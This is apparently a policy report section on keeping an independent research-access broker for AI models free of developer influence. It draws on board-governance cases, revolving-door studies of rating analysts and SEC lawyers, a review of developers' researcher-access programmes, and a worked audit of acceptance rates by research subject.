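The philanthropic donors have no seat on the board that now oversees their money. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported more than $5m for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals through a "rigorous review process". The Forum did not name the reviewers. The winners include universities and three organisations, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, that had agreed to assess OpenAI or Anthropic within a year. These three are capable organisations in a small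 field, so their selection is weak evidence of favouritism. Outsiders could check for it if the Forum named the reviewers and published their scores.

The fund's independence depended on a contractor, and the fund had no equally independent replacement when the contractor failed. The example broker's charter should name a body, such as a university, that would appoint a new administrator, and it should bar any funder from filling the role for more than a few months.

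The Forum has shown elsewhere that it can give outsiders a binding decision. It and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, are funding a study of whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, independent experts in biosafety and national security will review the results, and their review will determine whether and when the Forum publishes them. The experts can hold back hazardous findings, but a panel that could choose which studies to fund would constrain the companies more.

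### An advisory committee beside a company board

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) gives outsiders more of a formal role than the Frontier Model Forum does. Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter (now X) announced it in June 2017, according to GIFCT's *About* page. Its shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, lets one platform recognise terrorist material that another has already found. GIFCT later became a separate non-profit, but its founders kept control of the board and added an Independent Advisory Committee of governments, international bodies and civil society.

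In a July 2020 letter published by Human Rights Watch (2020), civil society groups criticized GIFCT's lack of transparency and the growing use of the database. They also feared that governments on the committee would encourage censorship without legal process. Erin Saltman, GIFCT's director of programming, suggested at a public discussion that the company-only board structure needed to evolve, according to Digital Watch's *Multistakeholder initiatives in content governance*.

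The committee has some real rights under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026). The board must respond formally to its recommendations and share summarised minutes. Members serve for up to three years and elect their own chair. They must step aside from matters that affect their finances, and the minutes record each recusal. A member can lose the seat for conduct that harms GIFCT's reputation, a standard broad enough to cover harsh public criticism, but only if two-thirds of the committee agree.

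The companies still make the final decisions. The committee's chair sits on the board without a vote and is a paid GIFCT contractor. GIFCT also employs the committee's secretariat, though it manages the secretariat jointly with the chair. The board endorses new committee members and periodically reviews the committee's composition. The committee accepted in GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) that GIFCT and the board have the "prerogative to ignore" its advice if they give reasons.

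The effort to enlarge the board gives some indication of the committee's influence. The committee made 31 recommendations for 2024 and praised progress on many of them. The board changed its bylaws to allow five to seven members, including at least one small platform. But X had left, so by March 2025 only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube remained. GIFCT (2025) announced that the wider membership had elected Discord and Twitch to join for 2026, and GIFCT (2026) presented the expansion as following an early human rights assessment.

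The enlarged board includes a wider range of companies, but companies still hold every vote. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, two seats are filled by annual election, while the three founders keep theirs. If the board decides by simple majority, the founders can outvote the two elected members by voting together.

Outsiders also bring their own interests. In March 2025, governments and international bodies held half of the committee's 20 seats. That year's report suggested that GIFCT consult widely and reconsider limiting the database to groups on United Nations terrorist lists. The organisations behind the 2020 letter had worried about this kind of growth.

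Even a committee with no company money may hesitate to criticise. The Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by governments and technology companies on violent extremist content, has a civil society advisory network. One member group resigned in 2023 and explained why in the Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023). The network had drafted reports on how well governments kept their commitments, and the governments pushed back strongly. The departing group said too many of its colleagues withheld criticism to keep their privileged access to officials. This is one side's account, but advisers with privileged access to developers would have just as strong an incentive to withhold criticism.

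### The Health Effects Institute, whose funders have no seats

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980, keeps its funders off its board. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry typically each provide about half of its core funding, but its board members come from fields such as science, law and public policy. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

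The institute also splits its scientific work between two committees. A research committee hears the sponsors' views on priorities, then selects and oversees the studies. A separate review committee assesses the final reports, and the institute publishes its commentary alongside the findings. Because the reviewers didn't choose the studies, they have no choice of their own to defend. A broker could likewise have different people select research proposals and judge the results.

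The arrangement proved useful in a dispute over two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups questioned the findings, but the researchers could not publish the data because it included confidential information about participants. The institute commissioned an independent team, which got access to the data and largely confirmed the original results in 2000. The institute was doing something close to an access broker's job, though half of its core funding came from an industry that stood to lose if the findings held up.

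Sponsors can influence a board they don't sit on if they approve its new members. If both sponsors had to approve each new member, neither could install a favourite alone, but either could reject a critic. Anyone using the institute as a model should first read the clause on vacancies in its current bylaws.

Two of the institute's advantages would be hard to reproduce. First, its sponsors have opposing interests, since one writes the rules that the other must obey, and each would notice if the institute favored the other. The example broker's foundations have no such reason to oppose developers, and some may hold shares in them. Second, the institute doesn't need a carmaker's permission to study the air.

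### Whether developers should have votes

Developers have good reasons to want seats on the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on its members' practices, argues that internal teams know their systems deeply and that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous, secure assessments. A board without that knowledge might approve an experiment that exposes model weights to theft, or reject a safe one out of fear. Companies that help write the rules may also be more willing to follow them.

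Expertise is a weak argument for giving a developer a vote, because the board can hear its advice without one. A stronger argument is that some developers may refuse to join unless they can vote. But a seat doesn't guarantee that a developer will stay, since X had a founder's seat at GIFCT and left anyway. If a developer insists, the broker could give it a vote on security standards and technical procedures, but not on the choice of director, individual projects, sanctions or the charter.

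The example broker has several ways to do this.

| Change | Effect on the votes | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Move the four nominees to an advisory committee | Five voters; three carry an ordinary decision and four a two-thirds one | Developers can still threaten to leave |
| Keep the nominees but exclude all of them from votes on developers' conduct | The same numbers, for those votes only | Someone must decide which votes qualify |
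| Cut the nominees from four to two | Seven outside members can reach six without them | One missing or friendly outside member leaves exactly six |
| Publish every recusal | None | Members may not admit a conflict |
| Give each member one fixed term | None | A member may hope for a developer's job afterwards |

The first is the cleanest. The broker could strengthen it by adopting GIFCT's duty to reply to advice and publishing the replies. It should also keep the developers' committee out of individual cases, since regular private advice on a critic's project can affect the outcome much as a vote would.

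If developers refuse to give up their seats, the second option protects the most important decisions. The charter should list these in advance, including contract enforcement, so that nobody has to argue about the deposit claim while a developer is in breach. The outside members should settle any doubt about whether a decision is on the list, because otherwise the nominees could vote on whether to exclude themselves.

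Publishing a register of recusals takes almost no effort. Each entry should give the member, the subject, the reason, and whether the person left the room or only declined to vote. An empty register would also deserve attention. If a board with four developer nominees spends a year renewing contracts and records no recusals, the most likely explanation is that nobody is applying the rule.

Fixed terms work best if they are long and not renewable. The Oversight Board's trustees, by contrast, depend on Meta for reappointment. Single terms of four or five years remove that dependence, and staggered end dates keep developers from replacing several members at once. The charter should also let members stay for up to a few months after their terms end, until their successors arrive. Otherwise, the nominees could gain a majority by delaying appointments.

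## Check who moves between the broker and the developers

Board members meet a few times a year, but the broker's staff decide every week which applications are ready for review, which of a developer's objections sound reasonable and whom to call when a researcher's access fails. The people best able to do this work have often come from a developer, and developers will often want to hire them. This movement of staff between an overseer and the industry it oversees is usually called the revolving door.

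### How a job change can affect decisions

A broker employee who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, even without a job offer. For example, a caseworker who knows that a developer pays far better may give its objections the benefit of the doubt.

People who come from a developer may still own its shares. At Anthropic's $965bn valuation, a former employee who kept 0.001% of the company would hold shares worth about $9.65m. A 1% fall in the company's value would cost that person $96,500, nearly half of the $200,000 the example broker can spend on each post.

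They also owe their old employer confidentiality, and some have promised not to criticise it. OpenAI once threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. Vox revealed this in May 2024, and OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Even ordinary confidentiality can be a problem, because a former engineer may know that a developer's technical objection is exaggerated but be unable to say why.

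Information passes both ways between friends. A caseworker having lunch with former colleagues might learn that a new model is late, and the colleagues might learn that a critical study is about to start.

But a broker that hired nobody with this background would have to take developers' word on technical questions. The prospect of a better job can also make staff work harder, if employers look for proven skill. Economists call this the human capital view of the revolving door. The opposing view, that staff do favours for future employers, is called rent-seeking or quid pro quo.

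### Credit analysts who joined the firms they rated

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and their analysts often leave for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings to estimate how departing analysts would have rated companies if they had no new job in prospect. It found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but found no sign that they inflated other firms' ratings.

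In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. She traced the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and linked them to 24,406 ratings of securitised products (investments built from pools of loans) issued between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected ratings that had proved wrong, and she measured each analyst's errors by the size of these corrections. She compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time.

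Investment banks preferred to hire accurate analysts. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank whose deals Moody's rated. To separate effort from talent, Kempf looked at how the same analysts performed as their chances of a bank job changed, for example when banks were hiring more. A one standard deviation rise in those chances improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

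Kempf also found favouritism. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, but general optimism didn't help them get hired. In a 2016 draft, Kempf reported that in their last year at Moody's, departing analysts did worse than their peers on their future employers' securities. Those securities made up less than 10% of what they rated, so their overall record was still better than their peers'.

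Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found that stock analysts also issued biased forecasts, target prices and recommendations in the year before they joined a firm they covered. Rating analysts may still influence ratings after they leave an agency. Using LinkedIn profiles, Jiang, Wang and Wang (2018) showed that the more former rating analysts an issuer employed, the more likely its new securities were to have inflated ratings. This could be because former analysts know how to get a deal past the agency, or because their old colleagues trust them too much.

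### Lawyers who left the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces investment laws, and many of its lawyers later join firms that defend clients against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracks 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measures toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

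SEC lawyers who left for firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher while at the agency. Damages were 28% higher when a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than typical. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability. They noted that if ability explained the whole difference, good lawyers who went to other kinds of firm should also have been tougher, but they weren't.

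But on some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when they joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni.

The study only covers what happens after the SEC files charges, so it misses any favour done by quietly dropping a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

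### Why the results differ and which ones apply

Much of the conflict between the studies arises because they asked different questions. Cornaggia and colleagues asked how analysts treated the one firm about to hire them, while Kempf asked how accurate analysts were overall. Both found that analysts favoured their future employer, but Kempf's analysts had plenty of other work in which to show their skill.

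The SEC lawyers went on to work for law firms, not for the companies they had sued. A law firm gains little from hiring a lawyer who was lenient toward another firm's client, and may prefer the one who gave it the most trouble in court. But a rated company benefits directly from a generous rating.

A broker's caseworker is in a riskier position. If applications are distributed in the same proportions as credits, about 133 of the 200 that the example broker receives each year concern its largest developer's models. Kempf's reassuring average depended on future employers accounting for less than a tenth of the work. At this broker, an employee who wanted to join the largest developer could bias two-thirds of the work.

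Skill is also harder to see at a broker. Kempf told ProMarket that her results would carry over only where outsiders can observe individual performance, personal reputation matters and the hiring industry needs skilled people. AI fits the last condition well, but a broker's decisions are mostly confidential, and there is no equivalent of a default to show later that a caseworker wrongly turned down a project. DeHaan and colleagues could not observe the equivalent of this admission stage at the SEC.

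The evidence about people arriving from industry is less worrying. ProMarket reports that the 52 analysts in Kempf's study who had previously worked at investment banks did not perform very differently from the others. deHaan and colleagues likewise found no systematic difference in a smaller set of cases handled by lawyers who had come from private firms. A broker should therefore worry more about where its staff want to work next than about where they worked before. But former AI employees who still hold shares in their old company may have more at stake than a former banker or lawyer.

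### Who has moved in AI

Public information about evaluators and state institutes shows movement in both directions.

| Person | Earlier role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI and DeepMind | Founder of METR |
| Page Hedley | Policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI | Co-founder of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum |
| Nick Cammarata | Researcher at OpenAI | Goodfire |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI | Head of AI safety at the US government's AI institute, from 2024 |
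| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and DeepMind | Chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute | Anthropic, from 2025 |
| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI, which later fired him |

Business Standard describes Barnes's career and Bak-Coleman describes Hedley's, which also includes a university research centre and a grantmaker. Bak-Coleman also reports that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser at another evaluator, Transluce. Not every evaluator began with former developer staff. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Transluce's founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, came mainly from academic research.

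The table lists well-known people, so it can't show how common such moves are. It also doesn't record how anyone behaved. Korbak went from a state institute to a developer and later became one of its public critics.

Brokers' staff pages usually list where current employees used to work, but drop people as soon as they leave, so the pages miss anyone who left to join a developer. Anyone judging a broker should ask it for a list of everyone who has left in the past three to five years, including board members and contractors, and where they went.

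### OpenAI's reported approach to Goodfire

A developer can also try to hire an organisation's entire staff by buying the organisation. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its four evaluators, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI had considered buying one of them, Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer while staff tried to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches.

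*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises the rest of the report. According to unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5bn or making another commercial arrangement. No deal followed because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Goodfire had announced a valuation of $1.25bn in February, so the suggested price was more than four times that.

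The account comes from unnamed sources cited by one outlet, The Information. IT之家 and Mowshowitz repeat its report without adding confirmation, so it is stronger evidence that talks took place than of the exact price. The outlet's newsletter, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, so the possible purchase would have brought back a former employee.

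If the report is right, Goodfire's managers turned down a large sum, which is evidence that they are independent of OpenAI. Their reported reason was commercial, though, and a company that plans to sell to several developers still needs to please them. Anthropic invested $1m in Goodfire in 2025 and owns a small part of it, so OpenAI has given deep access to a supplier partly owned by a rival.

OpenAI may be interested in other outside examiners too. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relayed another report by The Information in October that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a software security auditor. The firm had worked with OpenAI and also built security tools for Anthropic's Claude Code.

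A broker can protect itself from being bought by being a non-profit whose staff own no shares in it. Its charter should also forbid the transfer of its records to any developer, because the query logs and rejected applications might be worth more to a buyer than the organisation itself. These measures wouldn't stop a developer from hiring half the staff, but the broker should at least publish any approach from a developer, even an informal one, before it next negotiates access with that company.

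### Calculating movement at the example broker

Nine of the example broker's 30 staff (30%) came from developers. Suppose also that four of the last six people to leave (67%) joined a developer. That is less alarming when compared with the findings of the studies above.

| Group | Left for the related industry | Left for other jobs | Industry's share of leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's analysts | 67, to large investment banks | 94 | 42% |
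| SEC trial lawyers | 103, to private law firms | 37 | 74% |
| Example broker | 4, to developers | 2 | 67% |

The example broker falls between them. Six leavers are also too few to conclude much from. If its staff had the same tendency as the Moody's analysts, at least four of the six would join a developer by chance about one time in five.

The jobs people take after leaving the broker are best compared with those of similar people who never worked there. If most jobs for specialists in AI testing are at developers, most leavers will end up there whatever the broker does. It also helps to look at where leavers don't go. An article on ProMarket observed that the door between the SEC and the law firms that sue on behalf of investors "does not revolve", although the skills overlap and the pay is good. If a broker's leavers never join a university, a regulator or one of the developers' critics,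 it is worth asking why.

The positions that former developer employees hold at the broker matter more than their number. Three who write the recommendations on applications could shape most of the broker's decisions, while nine who maintain its computers pose little risk.

The most useful evidence is in the application files. Suppose ten of the staff handle applications, 20 each a year. A caseworker who leaves for the largest developer would have handled about 13 applications for its models in the final year. Reviewers who don't know the outcome could rescore all 13 and compare the results with the caseworker's own recommendations and with colleagues' recommendations from the same months. One or two odd decisions among 13 could easily be chance, so the broker should combine the results for several leavers. Even if all four leavers had handled applications and joined the same company, the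 broker would have only about 53 files to rescore.

### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

A cooling-off period delays a move or limits what someone may do after it. The SEC's version is narrow. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* explains that Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former enforcement chief, could not personally appear before the agency on clients' behalf for a year. He could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes.

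Kempf's findings support barring analysts only from joining banks they had recently rated. That rule would have addressed the favouritism, while a ban on joining any bank would have removed much of the analysts' reason to work hard. At a broker with only a few developers, the two rules are nearly the same, because a caseworker will probably have handled applications for every developer. The broker could make the narrower rule possible by assigning each caseworker to one or two developers at a time.

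California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that stop an employee from taking another job. A broker there can still refuse to discuss any application with a former employee for a year after they leave. It could also keep departing staff on its payroll, without access to files, before they start elsewhere. Six months' pay for all four leavers would cost at most $400,000 at $200,000 a year each, about 7% of a year's cash.

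Disclosure is far less burdensome. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required rating agencies to report analysts who joined companies they had helped to rate. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* relayed the first counts, going back to 2006: 82 analysts from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from Standard & Poor's. The counts don't show whether any rating was wrong, but researchers can use the reports to decide which ratings to examine. A broker should publish the same information about anyone who handled applications, and tell new employees that it will do so before they sign their contracts.

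### Shares, recusal and pay

The broker should require staff who decide on applications to sell their shares in developers. Shares in a private company are often hard to sell, and the company may control when current and former employees can sell them. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the holding, helps little when the owner knows what is in it. Staff who cannot sell should declare the holding and stay out of any decision that could affect its value, including decisions about rival developers. Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to answer criticism by saying that their staff have sold their shares, and argues that these sales don't settle whether the public can trust the overall structure.

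Recusing caseworkers from a former employer's cases need not overload their colleagues. If three of the ten caseworkers came from the largest developer, they could take the 67 applications for other companies' models, about 22 each. The other seven would share the remaining 133, or 19 each. With six caseworkers from that developer, the other four would have 33 applications each and the recusal system would start to fail. On these figures, the broker can safely recruit about a third of its caseworkers from the largest developer.

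Higher pay would make a developer's job less tempting, but the broker can't match market salaries. Business Standard reports that METR, itself a non-profit, advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Paying ten caseworkers that much would take about $5m of the example broker's $6m in cash. deHaan and colleagues point out that an agency that closes the revolving door will probably have to pay more or accept weaker candidates. The broker could instead raise pay only for the few senior people whose recommendations usually decide a case.

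### Developers' wish to keep evaluators away from rivals

Developers also worry about movement, because evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing safeguards with evaluators. One unnamed person said these included having company employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

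The fear is reasonable, because someone who has watched a training run at one company will remember it when they work at another. But the rule's effect depends on whether it covers people or organisations. METR has six employees at Anthropic and has agreed to assess a training run at OpenAI. A rule for individuals would require METR to send different people to each company, which it could manage with about 35 staff. If the rule covered organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies, and each evaluator would depend on a single developer.

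A broker cannot accept the organisational version, since its purpose is to deal with more than one developer. It can agree that no caseworker will see two developers' confidential material in the same period, and that caseworkers will wait some months before switching developers. It should also limit how long anyone stays with one company, perhaps to two years. Without that limit, the confidentiality rule would give each developer a permanent contact inside the broker, and the developer would be that contact's obvious next employer.

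## Check which research questions are eligible

A broker's caseworkers apply eligibility criteria that other people wrote. If the criteria favour some subjects over others, even an impartial caseworker will approve a lopsided set of projects. Anyone judging a broker should therefore read its criteria before its individual decisions.

Most of the evidence comes from developers' own programmes. A developer that gives away its own product may choose what it supports, so a narrow programme is not capture. But a broker that hands out developers' credits may also take on their conditions, as happened at the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Harrington and Vermeulen reported in 2024 that OpenAI had given it $1.25m in credits for research on safety, evaluation and societal impact, while Anthropic's credits were not for research on model safety. The donors had set these limits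 before any researcher applied.

### What developers offer

Two programmes give small grants of credits to people who study models. OpenAI reopened its Researcher Access Program in February 2025, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* explains who may apply. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) gives the equivalent rules as of 16 March.

Other programmes mainly support people who use models in their own field. Anthropic (2026) describes its AI for Science programme as focused on biology and the life sciences. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* covers free subscriptions for scientists. OpenAI (2026) invited economists in June to propose studies using its product usage data.

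| Programme | Who may apply | Stated topics | What it offers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or research organisations, and non-profits that do research, in supported countries | Seven areas, including alignment, fairness and misuse; the questions listed under each are only examples | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models, valid for 12 months | OpenAI, every three months |
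| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers in countries where Claude is available | Safety and alignment topics "we consider high priority" | Usually $1,000 in credits for standard models | Anthropic, monthly |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Adults and academic teams, with some countries excluded | High-impact science, especially biology | Credits, reportedly up to $20,000 a month | Anthropic, "in its sole discretion" |
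| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | Priority for researchers with relevant publications or unique data | Jobs, education, market structure and other economic effects | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant and approved usage data, for 2 to 12 months | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years | Natural sciences, mathematics, engineering and computer science | ChatGPT Plus for the researcher and up to two collaborators | First come, first served among eligible applicants |

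The $20,000 figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*, and it may be a total rather than a monthly amount. The Decoder also reports that applicants must pass a biosecurity review and that Anthropic excludes people from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Google had no programme of its own for researchers in 2024, so a broker comparing developers should ask Google for its current terms in writing.

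Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI lets researchers appeal a warning or the loss of their account, but mentions no appeal for rejected proposals. Anthropic mentions none for its External Researcher Access Program, and its AI for Science rules, updated in February 2026, require applicants to accept its decisions as binding.

### How the criteria steer research

OpenAI limits its programme to seven areas for now, though it welcomes suggestions for future ones. Proposals may address questions beyond the examples it lists, but according to its FAQ, reviewers check whether a proposal fits the programme's "research priorities". A researcher with two ideas will probably submit the one closer to the examples. Anthropic's programme is narrower, and the company tells researchers in other fields to buy their own credits.

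Affiliation rules exclude people before anyone reads their proposals. OpenAI's programme doesn't accept researchers without an institution. Harrington and Vermeulen noted a similar problem in EU law, where the definition of a researcher can leave out organisations that also do advocacy. They thought this exclusion was more likely to affect people who study AI's social impact. Country rules have a similar effect, since a researcher in an unsupported country can't get credits to study how a model describes that country's politics.

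The size of a grant also favours some methods. No rule excludes research on AI agents, but a $1,000 grant suits questionnaires much better. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, so the grant buys 100 million. Asking the model 1,000 short questions ten times each, at 2,000 tokens an exchange, uses 20 million tokens and costs $200. An agent working through a long task might use a million tokens per attempt, so the grant would run out after 100 attempts.

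An applicant who misses OpenAI's March review has to wait until June, and the credits arrive four to six weeks after that review ends. This is fine for a long-planned study but too slow for someone who notices that a model's behaviour changed last week and wants to study it now.

Both $1,000 programmes cover only models that anyone can buy. Embedded evaluators see more, but even they may have to keep to agreed questions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports this limit on Apollo Research's work at OpenAI.

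An eligible project can still be risky because both companies hold participants to their usage policies. Anthropic offers two alternatives. Researchers who focus on jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) can apply to a programme that pays for finding them. Those who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. The second route favours researchers with connections at the company over equally competent ones without them, even if nobody intended it.

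Limits on eligible research questions are harder to challenge when a developer can reject applications without giving a reason. Anthropic reserves the right to reject an application to its External Researcher Access Program "for any reason" and does not explain individual refusals. A critic of the company who receives no answer can't tell whether the proposal was weak, the topic was unwelcome or the month's funding had run out.

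### Written exclusions and inferred ones

An audit should distinguish written exclusions from inferred ones, because critics can quote a written exclusion, but a developer can truthfully deny an inferred one by pointing to the text.

| Kind of question | What the written rules provide | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The two $1,000 programmes offer queries to models | Researchers cannot inspect the data |
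| Model internals | OpenAI invites work on how models work "mechanistically", but offers credits for its public models | The question is eligible, but the programme doesn't provide the access needed to answer it |
| Labour and market effects | Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program excludes fields other than safety and alignment; OpenAI's Exchange invites these questions | OpenAI's priorities may favour comfortable versions of them |
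| Developers' own conduct | No programme lists it as a topic, and none of the published criteria bans it | Many researchers probably expect a refusal and don't apply |
| Safeguard failures | OpenAI invites research on misuse; both companies keep their usage policies in force | Researchers may avoid the most revealing tests |

OpenAI's *Early access terms*, which cover a separate scheme, have a broader ban. They restrict use to safety research and forbid participants to extract or try to extract OpenAI's technology. Some legitimate research comes close to that, such as work cited by Harrington and Vermeulen that identified the top layer of closed models from the probabilities their APIs returned. The terms do not mention such research, so we can only infer whether OpenAI would object.

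OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange is the strongest evidence that developers don't fund only safe subjects. Its topics include market concentration, bargaining power and dependence on platforms, all of which could lead to awkward findings about OpenAI. A six-month project would receive $70,000, which is 70 times the usual credit grant. OpenAI promises researchers independence in design and analysis, but it ranks proposals partly by their relevance to its own economists' priorities, expects researchers to share intermediate findings and coordinates publication.

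Anthropic went further in a pilot that gave outsiders results drawn from real conversations with Claude. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people handed Claude consequential work in over half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that they mostly kept such work for themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design, which is a good argument for letting outsiders choose the questions.

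The method still limited what the researchers could ask. Claude read a sample of conversations and answered their fixed questions about each one. They saw only grouped results, and the system dropped any group with too few conversations or users. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) indicates that the system does not support studies that follow people over time. The system would therefore suit research on common habits, but not on rare harms or on whether lonely users become more dependent over several months.

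These limits are easier to justify than most because they protect users' privacy. Anthropic also removed or altered some groups that described how users had evaded its safeguards. Fewer than 5% of groups and conversations were affected in each study, and Anthropic gave the researchers its reasons. But a study of safeguard failures would lose a much larger share of its data.

Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, with expertise it lacked. That is understandable for a pilot, but a permanent programme would need an open call. None of the three studies concerned Anthropic's own conduct, though three is too few to show that a proposal to study it would be rejected.

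### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager set out what a research API should provide. As Harrington and Vermeulen summarise it, the API would give researchers more information about the model, the probabilities behind its answers, stable versions, fine-tuning and access to families of related models. The two $1,000 programmes offer none of these beyond what an ordinary customer can buy.

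OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on replying to applicants. OpenAI did not reply to rejected applicants in 2024 but now promises an email after each review. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* promised contact within a few business days, but now applicants who hear nothing after the monthly review should assume they were rejected.

Developers have opened up most on usage data. In 2024, none of the six developers that Harrington and Vermeulen studied shared any information about usage trends. Anthropic's pilot and OpenAI's Exchange now give researchers some of this information, but the companies still choose which researchers get it.

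### Developers' reasons

Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month. Giving $1,000 in credits to 2,000 applicants a month would be worth $24m a year at list price. That cost justifies limiting the number of grants, but a lottery among sound proposals would limit it just as well without favouring any subject. OpenAI already awards some access without judging each project. In November it offered 50,000 ChatGPT grants to eligible scientists on a first-come, first-served basis, according to *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. However, its list of eligible fields left out the social sciences.

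The risk of misuse justifies narrower restrictions. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that a malicious user and a safety researcher probing the same weakness look alike to a developer. Anthropic also argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. These concerns support checks on people who want to study pathogens or cyberattacks, but they don't justify excluding labour economists.

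Trade secrets are the hardest case because they overlap with what outsiders need to know. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a person familiar with the talks between developers and evaluators, who said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. A developer could refuse almost any question about training by claiming that the answer would reveal a trade secret. A broker should ask which document or number is secret, and whether the researcher could answer the question without it.

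### Auditing the docket

A docket is the full list of proposals a broker has received and its decision on each. An auditor should sort the proposals by subject without seeing the decisions, then compare acceptance rates across subjects. Suppose the example broker's 200 proposals in one year fall into two groups.

| Subject | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | 140 | 84 | 60% |
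| Developers' conduct | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 96 | 48% |

The gap is 40 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far the gap might vary by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 140 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60), or about 6.6 points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 27 to 53 points. If both groups had the same chance of acceptance, a gap this large would arise less than once in a million years of applications.

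The calculation treats the decisions as independent, which they aren't if the same few people make them all. Even so, chance is a very poor explanation. At a 60% acceptance rate, the broker would have approved 36 conduct proposals instead of 12.

Weaker proposals could explain part of the gap. Suppose outside reviewers who do not know the decisions rate the science in every proposal as strong or weak.

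| Subject | Strong proposals accepted | Weak proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | 76 of 100 (76%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Developers' conduct | 9 of 30 (30%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

If the broker had treated conduct proposals like behaviour proposals of the same quality, it would have accepted about 29 of the 60, or 48%. Lower quality therefore explains 12 points of the gap but not the other 28.

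Reviewers should score feasibility separately from scientific quality. A study of how a developer handled a safety incident may be infeasible only because the developer won't release the documents. If reviewers mark it down as bad science, the score won't show that the developer's refusal was the reason.

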